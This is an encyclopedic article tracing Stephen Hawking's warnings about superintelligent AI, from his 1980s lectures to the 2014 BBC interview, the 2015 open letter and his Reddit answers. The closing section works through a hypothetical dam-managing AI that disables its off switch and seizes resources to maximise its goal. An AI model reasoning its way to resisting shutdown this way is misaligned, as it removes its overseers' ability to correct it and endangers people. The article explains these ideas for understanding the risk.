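# Stephen Hawking's warnings that superintelligent AI could end the human race

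## Who Hawking was, and what he said about thinking machines before 2014

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was an English theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge. In the last years of his life, he warned that machines more intelligent than people could end the human race, though he also said they could be the best thing ever to happen to it. His famous warnings date from 2014 on, but he had occasionally talked about thinking machines since 1980. Some of his best-known sentences have earlier versions about dangers other than intelligent machines.

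As a physicist, Hawking worked on gravity and the origin of the universe, and he predicted that black holes slowly evaporate by giving off what is now called Hawking radiation. The Royal Society elected him in 1974, according to the memoir *Stephen William Hawking CH CBE* (Carr, Ellis and colleagues, 2020). In 1979 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics, a chair once held by Isaac Newton. His popular book *A Brief History of Time* made him one of the most famous scientists alive; by 1998 it had sold 9 million copies in 33 languages, according to the White House's *Millennium Evening Guest Lecturer Stephen Hawking*. When he was 21, doctors had diagnosed him with motor neurone disease, which gradually paralysed him. They gave him two years to live, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Stephen Hawking*. A tracheotomy in the mid-1980s took away his voice. From then on he answered questions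 through a computer and a voice synthesizer, a cumbersome process that Klotz describes in *Stephen Hawking's Excellent Adventure*. This may be one reason the same prepared passages appear in his interviews years apart.

Hawking was not an AI researcher. He discussed AI in lectures, interviews and popular writing, drawing more on physics and evolution than on computer science.

Superintelligence is machine intelligence far above the human level in nearly every kind of thinking. Full AI, Hawking's phrase, means a machine that matches or surpasses human intelligence in general rather than at one task. He told the BBC in December 2014 that its development "could spell the end of the human race". Alignment means making an AI's goals agree with what people want. In a 2015 talk, quoted in *Stephen Hawking on A.I*, a page of his quotations, he described this as giving computers "goals aligned with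 ours". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, is the observation that computer chips roughly double in capacity every 18 months to two years.

Hawking made an early remark about computers on 29 April 1980, at the end of his inaugural lecture as Lucasian professor, which one of his students read for him. In the lecture, which he reprinted in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (1994), he asked whether physicists were close to a complete theory of the universe. He thought they might have about twenty years of work left, then added, "on a slightly alarmist note", that they might not get much longer than that. Computers still needed human direction, but if one extrapolated their recent progress, it seemed quite possible that they would "take over altogether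 in theoretical physics". The remark was half a joke and put only one profession at risk, but he would extrapolate from rates of improvement in the same way for the next four decades.

### "Life in the Universe"

He put the subject in a wider context in the lecture *Life in the Universe*, which his website dates to 1996, though parts of the text are older. Its claim that computer viruses are a form of life had appeared in a speech at a computer trade show in Boston, which Watts reported on 4 August 1994 in *Hawking says computer virus is form of life* (1994). The Moscow Times' *Computer Virus* identifies the speech as a keynote at Macworld Expo that same week. The lecture also describes the July 1994 collision of a comet with Jupiter as "just observed". Hawking therefore probably wrote most of the lecture for the summer of 1994 and kept using it.

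Hawking's claim about viruses follows from his definition of life as any ordered system that can resist the tendency toward disorder and reproduce itself. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder always increases, but order can grow in one place if disorder grows by more in the surroundings. A living thing manages this by taking in ordered energy, such as food or sunlight, and giving out heat. It usually has two parts, a set of instructions and a mechanism to carry them out. In biology these are genes and metabolism, but the definition doesn't require them to be biological. A computer virus has the instructions and borrows its mechanism from the host computer, as a biological virus does from a cell. Hawking therefore counted it as life, and remarked that the only life people had created so far was "purely destructive".

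The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, whom Watts asked for a comment, agreed that computer viruses are about as alive as ordinary ones but thought that was "not very alive", since both lack independence. A partial answer in the lecture is that most living things, including people, depend on other living things. Hawking needed only the more general point that life could be made of electronics, which Dawkins's objection does not refute.

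He then divided the history of life on Earth into three phases. In the Darwinian phase, which lasted about three and a half billion years, natural selection worked on random mutations, and information was passed down only through DNA. For the last ten thousand years, humans have been in an "external transmission phase", in which genes have hardly changed but each generation passes on a growing store of knowledge through language, especially writing. The third phase, which is just beginning, is self-design, in which intelligent beings change their own makeup.

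Hawking estimated the difference in speed between the first two phases. Human DNA has about three billion units, but much of it is redundant or inactive, and he guessed that it holds perhaps a hundred million bits of useful information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A paperback novel might hold two million bits, so the useful information in human DNA would fill about 50 novels. That information had changed by a few million bits over the several million years since the split from the apes, or roughly one bit a year. He compared this with the roughly 50,000 new books published in English each year, which at two million bits each contain a hundred billion bits.

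That is a raw ratio of a hundred billion to one. Hawking said most of what people print is garbage, so he put the rate for useful information at "millions, if not billions" of times the genetic one. That discount is generous, since the ratio would still be a million to one if only one printed bit in 100,000 were useful. The choice of unit is the weaker part of the calculation, because bits measure the amount of text or DNA, and a bit of DNA that alters how a brain grows is not obviously worth the same as a bit of a novel. The calculation shows that culture changes far faster than genes, which few people would dispute, but it does not measure how fast intelligence can grow.

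The mismatch in speed worried him for two reasons. First, brains still evolve on the Darwinian timescale, so nobody can keep up with what is written. Reading through a national library at a book a day would take 15,000 years, and people would write many more books in that time. Second, humans have kept the aggressive instincts of cave dwellers, which once helped them survive and could now destroy them. He called nuclear war "still the most immediate danger", then listed the release of a genetically engineered virus and a runaway greenhouse effect, but did not mention computers among the dangers.

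Hawking thought evolution would take too long to make people cleverer and kinder, so he expected them to edit their own genes. They would begin with single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis and move on to intelligence and aggression within the next century. Governments would pass laws against it, and some people would break them. Unaltered humans "won't be able to compete" and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant". That would leave the world to people who design their own successors and keep "improving themselves at an ever-increasing rate".

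In 2014, Hawking told the BBC that full AI would "redesign itself at an ever increasing rate" and that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". He had described the same course of events twenty years earlier, in much of the same wording, but with genetically altered people in place of machines.

Hawking discussed machines in the lecture in connection with space travel. Even at the speed of light, a round trip to the nearest star would take at least eight years, and one to the centre of the galaxy about a hundred thousand, too long for creatures made of DNA unless engineers can make them last. He said it would be easier to send machines that could land on a planet, mine it and build more machines. These would be a new form of life, able to design themselves, and "could eventually replace DNA based life", as DNA may have replaced some earlier chemistry. Hawking presented this without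 alarm, as one more step in a history billions of years long, and did not ask what goals such machines would have or what would happen to the people who sent them.

### The White House lecture

*Science in the Next Millennium*, Hawking's lecture to President Clinton and guests on 6 March 1998, makes a more definite argument about computers. He said they were fast but showed "no sign of intelligence", which was unsurprising because they were less complex than an earthworm's brain. But Moore's law would probably carry them to the complexity of a human brain. He argued that if very complicated molecules can make a person intelligent, equally complicated circuits should be able to make a computer act intelligently. Intelligent computers could then "presumably" design others of still greater complexity and intelligence. His later warnings depend largely on this last step, recursive self-improvement,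 in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, without human help.

Hawking drew no warning from this in 1998. He said biological systems would have to grow more complex if they were "to keep ahead of electronic ones", but that he was predicting human genetic engineering, not recommending it, and he expected little of this to happen within a hundred years. That timetable seems slow given his premise of a doubling every 18 months, which would mean sixty-six doublings in a century, though he also said that such growth cannot go on for ever. Carlin reported laughter and applause from the audience in *Big Bang for Bill Clinton*, and devoted one paragraph to the computers.

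### The *Focus* interview of 2001

Three years later the tone had changed. In September 2001 the German magazine *Focus* published an interview with Hawking alongside an introduction to his forthcoming book *The Universe in a Nutshell*, and newspapers in several countries picked it up. The *Observer* ran Paton Walsh's "Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking" (2001), and the *Independent on Sunday* ran Carrell's "Hawking: it's time for GM people" (2001). Paton Walsh wrote that computers double their performance every month, but the figure in the other reports is 18 months. Sue Mayer of Genewatch, a policy research group, told Paton Walsh that it was "naive to think that genetic engineering will help us stay ahead of computers".

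The website KurzweilAI.net, which had also carried the story, asked Hawking for his original English, and Angelica published it on 14 September in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (2001). *Focus* had asked him whether robots with a superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super race were more likely to succeed mankind, and most of his answer was about likelihood. He said genetic engineering would improve the human race, but slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genes, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger" that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He then gave advice that did not involve genetic engineering: "We urgently need to develop direct connections to the brain", so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

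"Misquoted" is a little strong, though. The Associated Press report that many papers used, *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), quoted the passage on brain connections almost in full. It also quoted Hawking as saying of genetic engineering that "we should follow this road" if biological systems are to remain superior to electronic ones. That sentence is not in the English answer he supplied, but its second half is very close to what he had said at the White House. He may have written it elsewhere in the interview, or *Focus* may have taken it from the book. Either way, the journalists did not invent the idea that improved humans might keep ahead of machines. Their main error was to present his slow, long-term option as his urgent one.

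In October he gave almost word for word the same answer in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001). Highfield had suggested that Hawking thought altered humans were necessary because he feared AI, and Hawking did not correct him.

### Eighteen years against eighteen months

If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles twelve times in the 18 years the first engineered child takes to grow up, an increase by a factor of 4,096. To keep pace, each human generation would have to improve on its parents by the same factor. If the doubling time is two years, as in the slower version of Moore's law, there are nine doublings and the factor is 512. Hawking's conclusion still holds, because no plausible change to the genes would make a child 500 times as capable as its parents.

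The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who ran the website, had already replied on 5 September, in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), to the version in the newspapers. He thought Hawking's view of the speed of machine progress was "essentially on target" but called genetic engineering "absurdly slow" as a response. He argued that even gene therapy for adults would not help, since it would leave people with brains made of neurons, and electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster. He welcomed the connection between brain and computer as "reasonable, desirable and inevitable", but did not expect it to preserve human superiority for long. He thought it would keep pace with AI until around the middle of the century, after which the biological part of any combined mind would be trivial. Hawking wanted the link so that machines would not take over, whereas Kurzweil saw the merger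 as the next step of human civilisation and did not regard strong AI as a fate to avoid.

Kurzweil also saw that the argument from Moore's law was incomplete. He thought that faster hardware would not be enough and that people would also have to learn how the brain works, which he expected them to do within thirty years.

He was right about the gap. Doubling a computer's speed and memory twelve times does not double its intelligence twelve times. A payroll program on a machine 4,000 times faster prints the same payslips sooner. There was evidence for this well before 2001. In an article on the failed forecasts of AI, the researcher Rolf Pfeifer recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, announced in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. At Hawking's rate of doubling, computers would have become about 10,000 times more powerful in that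 time, but no machine in 1985 came close to what Simon described. The White House argument has the same flaw. A circuit as complicated as a brain might be able to think, but only if somebody, or some process of learning, arranges it in the right way, and Moore's law can't be used to predict when that will happen.

The makers of the AI systems of the 2020s trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. They did not work from a finished map of the brain, which was Kurzweil's own candidate for the missing piece. Their methods need a great deal of computing power, so Hawking was not wrong to watch the hardware, but its progress was a poor guide to when such systems would arrive.

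He was still using the comparison of 18 years with 18 months in December 2014, when he gave it to the *Financial Times* in nearly the same words as in 2001. The passage, as printed in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, omits the connection to the brain and ends with humans "superseded".

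## 2014: the newspaper article and the BBC interview

Hawking's first widely read warning about AI was *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, written with Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek and published in the Huffington Post in April 2014. The article opened with the film *Transcendence*, then just being released, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher. The four scientists wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that this could be "our worst mistake ever". The *Independent* ran almost the same text on 1 May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with only Hawking's name in the headline. io9 also put only his name in its headline, *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*, and named the other three further down.

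Hawking was probably not the article's main author. Tegmark (2017) describes its origins in *Life 3.0*. That spring Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. On 15 March about thirty students, professors and others met at his house to discuss what the institute should do. Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics and a colleague at MIT, suggested a newspaper article that would make the safety of AI harder to ignore. Tegmark then recruited Hawking, whom he knew, and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom he had not yet met. The article went through many edits, but the *New York Times* and many other American papers turned it down, so Tegmark posted it on his own Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the site's front page.

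Tegmark probably wrote the first draft, though he doesn't say who did. His book *Life 3.0* lists the same four things a superintelligence might do, in the same words and without quotation marks, but he could have been reusing a jointly written text. One Swedish mathematician guessed in 2014 that Tegmark had initiated and written the article, because an earlier piece by Tegmark was very similar in content and style. Hawking's share is unknown, but he reused the last sentence of the Huffington Post version almost exactly in his endorsement of the book.

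Scientific American later reported that Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were all responding to Tegmark's initiative. This is only partly true of Hawking. Tegmark gave him an occasion to speak out and perhaps a text, but Hawking had already described self-improving computers in 1998 and called a computer takeover "a real danger" in 2001.

### The argument of the article

The four scientists saw recent successes, such as self-driving cars and a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as early signs of much larger ones. They hoped AI might help end war, disease and poverty. They said creating it would be "the biggest event in human history", but might also be the last.

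Their argument starts from the claim that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" so as to compute better than a human brain does. This is sounder than Hawking's 1998 White House argument, which relied on Moore's law to bring computers up to the complexity of a brain, because it makes no forecast. For the same reason it proves less, since no physical law forbids a city on the Moon either, and nobody can work out from that when one will be built, if ever.

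The next step comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. In a 1965 passage that Tegmark quotes in his book, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The article keeps Good's reasoning but weakens his "unquestionably" to "possible". Ray Solomonoff, another AI pioneer, had also expected a sudden change. In a 1967 warning that The Conversation reprinted in reply to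 Hawking, he imagined researchers with no serious experience of machine intelligence having a very intelligent machine a month later.

The four wrote that such machines might outsmart financial markets, invent more than human researchers, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They said the effect of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They did not explain why a very capable machine would resist control, a question Hawking took up in 2015.

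They ended the article with a complaint that hardly anyone was preparing. If a superior alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would not just reply that the lights would be left on, but that was "more or less what is happening with AI". The comparison is imperfect, because the aliens would arrive whatever anyone did, whereas people decide whether and how to build AI. If anything, that makes the lack of preparation harder to excuse.

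The scientists wrote that little serious research was under way outside four non-profit institutes, which they named. The *Independent* did not mention in its notes on the authors that Tegmark had helped to found one of the four. Another, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), described Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as its advisers when it announced the article. The authors were in effect recommending their own institutes, and the *Independent* should have told its readers.

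### Would self-improvement run away?

Good's argument shows that a machine better than people at designing machines could build a better one still, but an explosion also depends on how long each redesign takes, which the argument does not establish. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, there is an explosion, because any number of redesigns would take less than two years in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If the easy improvements come first and each redesign takes 50% longer than the last, ten redesigns take about 113 years. This is still recursive self-improvement, but it is too slow to be an explosion.

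Nobody in 2014 had data on whether AI could speed up its own improvement, but by late 2026 there was some, because AI systems were doing part of the work of AI research. *Updates from METR report* (2026), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, splits this loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop might not speed up if the amount of computing power stayed fixed. The second link is the doubtful one, because researchers need computers to run experiments, and extra labour is of little use while they wait for results. Davidson estimates that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting that limit. He thinks this rules out the strictest versions of the objection, though computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and he calls an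 intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

OpenAI published how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of its own code before any further training. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as prediction improves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

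That might be the early part of an explosion, but there are more ordinary explanations. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. The company may have fixed the problem and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on a broader index of AI capabilities roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and its progress was about as steady afterward as before. Coding agents can hardly explain OpenAI's speedup, because they were not good enough in 2024. Both companies may have learned, a year apart, to train models to reason at length.

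Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices do not show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's figures. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

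People also still take part in AI research. Davidson thinks it will be fully automated sooner than he had expected, but he treats that as still to come. An AI that doubles a laboratory's speed falls short of the machine Good described, which surpasses every person at everything.

So the loop that Good imagined now exists in part, with people still involved. An intelligence explosion would require each speed-up to lead to further ones, and the data since February 2026 cover too short a time to tell whether this is happening. Laboratories take the possibility seriously. Kaplan warns against something close to what Hawking feared, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

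### Were physicists the right people to say it?

Some readers in 2014 gave little weight to the three physicists' views because AI was not their field. This complaint is partly fair. Physicists can speak with authority on whether a law of nature forbids a machine cleverer than a brain, but they have no special knowledge of how hard it would be to build one or how fast it would improve.

Russell, who signed the article with the three physicists, worked in AI and had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. His signature made it harder to dismiss the warning as coming from people outside the field. When Tegmark met him in a Paris café that June, Russell said that progress in AI had convinced him human-level machines were a real possibility this century. He said that a good outcome was not guaranteed, and that the problems were so hard that work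 on them should start at once.

Other experts disagreed with Russell. Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist and former MIT professor, told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was 100 per cent sure that superhuman AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and he refused to lower the figure to 99 per cent. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell's signature could therefore prove, at most, that the worry was not a layman's mistake.

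The more confident sceptics' position has since weakened. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that many in his field used to say there would be plenty of warning before a machine takeover, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or AI solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. They said that would be the time to panic. He now writes that "the wild prophecies have come true", meaning the warning signs and not the takeover.

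### The BBC interview

In June 2014 Hawking repeated the warning on John Oliver's comedy show. According to Business Insider's *Physicist Stephen Hawking Demonstrates Perfect Comic Timing With John Oliver*, when Oliver proposed unplugging the machine, Hawking replied with a story about a computer that declares itself God just before lightning strikes the plug.

Hawking made his best-known statement about AI on 2 December, at an event where Intel presented the new communication system it had spent three years developing with him (Intel, 2014). He selected characters by moving his cheek, and an infrared switch on his glasses detected the movement. Software from the British company SwiftKey learned from his writing and predicted his next words, so he had to type less than a fifth of the characters. The system doubled his typing speed.

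Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, explains in *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that he asked Hawking about AI because SwiftKey's software used machine learning. Hawking began by saying, in the fuller wording that AFP (2014) printed, that "the primitive forms of artificial intelligence we already have, have proved very useful". But he thought that "the development of full artificial intelligence" could "spell the end of the human race". Once humans had developed it, he said, it would "take off on its own" and keep redesigning itself faster and faster. People evolve too slowly to keep up and "would be superseded".

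He gave the *Financial Times* a nearly identical answer, beginning with the comparison of speeds from 2001. He called AI a danger "in the not-too-distant future" if it could design improvements to itself.

Hawking told the BBC that full AI *could* end the human race. He was more definite that, once it existed, it *would* take off and people *would* be superseded, although this takeover depends on an unproven intelligence explosion. He gave no date and did not say that anyone would succeed in building full AI.

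Hawking told the BBC that humans would be "superseded", but being superseded can leave a species alive, as horses were when cars replaced them on the roads. In *Life in the Universe* he had distinguished the two outcomes, saying that unaltered humans would "die out, or become unimportant". In the BBC answer he did not separate them or explain why machines that outdid people would also destroy them.

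Press reports made the warning sound more certain or more violent. AFP compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films, in which machines hunt people down, but Hawking had not mentioned the films. The Financial Times opened its article with a "near-certainty" of technological catastrophe, but Hawking, quoted further down, applied those words to a disaster of any kind on Earth within the next 1,000 or 10,000 years. He had named nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses as possible causes.

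### The replies

The BBC article *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* contrasted his remark with the more hopeful view of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would help solve many of the world's problems. But he expected full AI within a few decades, and he said nobody could know whether it would help people without limit, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them.

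Ben Medlock, SwiftKey's co-founder, welcomed the warning but disagreed about timing. He told Cellan-Jones that the history of AI had been one of over-optimism since Turing, and that people "dramatically underestimate the complexity of the natural world and the human mind". He advised treating any claim that full AI was imminent with great scepticism. This was sensible in 2014, but Medlock judged how far off full AI was by how hard it would be to replicate the processes of the brain, and later systems became capable of a wide range of tasks without replicating them.

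Mark Bishop, an AI researcher at Goldsmiths in London, went further and argued that full AI was impossible. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he agreed with Hawking that a program able to reproduce all human mental abilities would eventually lead to a runaway effect, but he denied, for three reasons, that such a program was possible.

His first reason was that computers do not understand anything, a claim he based on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. In the usual version, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them, and Searle held that a computer is in the same position. Philosophers still dispute this. But the man's answers are correct by assumption, so the thought experiment cannot show that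 a machine will give wrong ones. A machine that could answer every question about chip design correctly could design chips, even if it understood nothing.

Bishop's second reason was that computers are not conscious. He argued that if running a program were enough to make a robot conscious, then consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in his cup of tea. He considered this absurd and concluded that no robot is conscious. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't affect Hawking's warning, which was about what machines might do. Tegmark gives the example of a person hit by a driverless car, who is harmed whether or not the car feels anything.

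The third reason does concern ability. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had argued that mathematicians reach some proofs in a way that no computation can reproduce. He started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose held that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their minds cannot work by such rules. Critics have long answered that people can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, which they often don't.

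AI's results in mathematics have also provided a practical answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by AI, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. It came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper horribly written, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones researchers had been using. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Stochastic Parrots Have Apparently Proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

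Penrose may still be right about how people do mathematics, but his argument no longer gives any reason to think that machines can't do it at the highest level, and Bishop's argument relied on that claim. Bishop himself feared that autonomous weapons too stupid to be trusted might turn a crisis into a catastrophe when set against each other. He thought AI could threaten humanity's existence without becoming more intelligent than people, and Hawking's argument doesn't contradict this.

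## 2015 and 2016: the open letter, the argument about goals and the Cambridge centre

In October 2015, Hawking answered questions on the discussion website Reddit and explained why he thought machines that outdid people would also harm them. He had not given his reasons when he spoke to the BBC in December 2014. Before the Reddit session, he had also signed an open letter on AI that was much milder than his own remarks. The letter led to the first grant programme for academic research on keeping advanced AI safe.

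### The open letter of January 2015

The letter came out of a conference on the future of AI that FLI held in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and FLI eventually counted more than 11,000 signatures.

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only four paragraphs long. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and might help to eradicate disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The phrase closest to a warning was "potential pitfalls". They did not predict extinction, mention superintelligence or ask anyone to stop or slow down.

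People who disagreed about the danger signed the same open letter. They included Hawking, Musk and Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, did not share Hawking's urgency. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion from March 2015, summarises a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near and that people should talk about the risk but not yet act on it. The signatures are good evidence that AI researchers thought safety research worthwhile, but they do not show that the researchers expected a catastrophe.

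With the letter came a longer list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the same title. They thank about twenty people by name for their help, but not Hawking, so he probably did little more than sign. The first half deals with the near future. It covers AI's effects on jobs and inequality, questions of law and ethics such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and four technical problems:

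- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not also do something unwanted.
- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

The example for validity is a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designer should have made a clean floor the goal.

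In the second half, Russell and colleagues apply the same four headings to future systems that surpass people at most mental tasks. They treat an intelligence explosion as an open question, and quote a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that was sceptical of the idea but wanted more research on how complex systems might behave. They justify working on such remote problems by comparing the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down.

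Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, complained that within a day the media had called the open letter "apocalyptic" and a warning of "a robot uprising". When Musk gave money for the research, The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. Another headline, which the Oxford Martin School reposted in July, was *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Nothing in the letter supports either headline. Journalists misreported the letter more than they misreported Hawking, its most famous signatory, who had told the BBC only six weeks before the letter that AI could end the human race. They evidently read the letter in light of that warning.

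### The money that followed

Musk pledged $10 million to FLI in mid-January. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the widespread agreement among AI researchers persuaded him. By that account, the professional signatories influenced his decision more than Hawking did.

Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and on 1 July 2015 FLI announced that it would support 37 of them with about $7 million. Of this, $6 million came from Musk's gift and $1,186,000 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had judged that there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of his pledge for whichever areas later looked most promising.

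The average grant was a little under $200,000. Three projects were about how an AI system could learn people's preferences by watching what they do. Others dealt with the economic effects of AI, with systems that can explain their decisions, and with systems that detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation. One of the smaller grants, $136,000, went to a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, and $1.5 million went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI policy.

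Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) acknowledges weaknesses in the programme. The main risk was that the research might prove useless, because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. FLI had also advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was "somewhat under-represented". In hindsight that was a serious gap, since the most capable systems of the 2020s came out of deep learning. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the applications.

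Hawking also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) of 28 July, which called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 researchers in AI or robotics. The letter was about cheap weapons that people could build within years and use against each other, a danger that does not depend on superintelligence.

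### "Competence", not malice

Hawking made his fullest case in his answers on Reddit, which *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted. The first questioner taught AI and regularly had what they called "The Terminator Conversation" with students, telling them that software has no motives and merely optimises, ruthlessly, a function that people wrote. The teacher asked whether Hawking disagreed. Hawking did not, and replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, he said, and people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill because it is in the way.

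Tegmark had already used the example in *Let's Get Prepared!*, his answer to the question about thinking machines that the website Edge put to nearly 200 intellectuals in January 2015. In his version, the builders of a hydroelectric dam also find an anthill on the site, and the conclusion is "too bad for the ants", the same words that Hawking used nine months later. Hawking may have borrowed the example, or Tegmark may have helped him with his answers. The text in which Edge posed its question quoted Hawking's BBC remark, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*.

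Asked about timing, Hawking said researchers had no consensus and advised readers not to trust anyone who was sure that human-level AI would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime. His answer was more cautious than that of Tegmark, who reported that most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference put the odds above 50 per cent. Hawking's answer was also safer, because the attendees were not a random sample of researchers. He wanted research on making AI beneficial to start at once, not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on", because it might take decades.

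Another reader doubted that a creature could ever be more intelligent than its creator. Hawking answered that humans had evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors, and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. Neither example quite fits, because ancestors do not design their descendants. A chess program that beats the people who wrote it would have been a better example.

Hawking was gloomier about jobs. He said that if machines produced everything people needed, everyone could live in luxury or most people could end up miserably poor, depending on how the machines' owners shared the wealth. He thought the trend so far was toward the second outcome.

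### Why almost any goal might lead to trouble

Hawking's anthill analogy shows how a powerful agent can do harm without ill will. To explain why an AI would also resist people who tried to stop it, he relied on an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which also appears in the research priorities. Omohundro held that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its final goal was, because both would help it reach that goal. Such aims are called instrumental goals.

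Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of its dams, with the single goal of generating as much electricity as possible over the next ten years. The AI can generate 100 units a year, for a total of 1,000. But there is an even chance that the company will switch it off permanently after three years, when it will have generated only 300. Its expected total is therefore 650 units, halfway between the two. If it can disable the switch by giving up 20 units, its expected total rises to 980. An AI that always picks the action with the highest expected total will disable the switch, although nobody programmed it to protect itself.

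The same reasoning applies to resources. With more money and land, the AI could build another dam and generate more electricity. If the dam would flood a village, the AI would give the houses no weight unless somebody had included them in its goal. Much the same argument applies to other goals. An AI tasked with curing malaria would also cure fewer people if someone switched it off.

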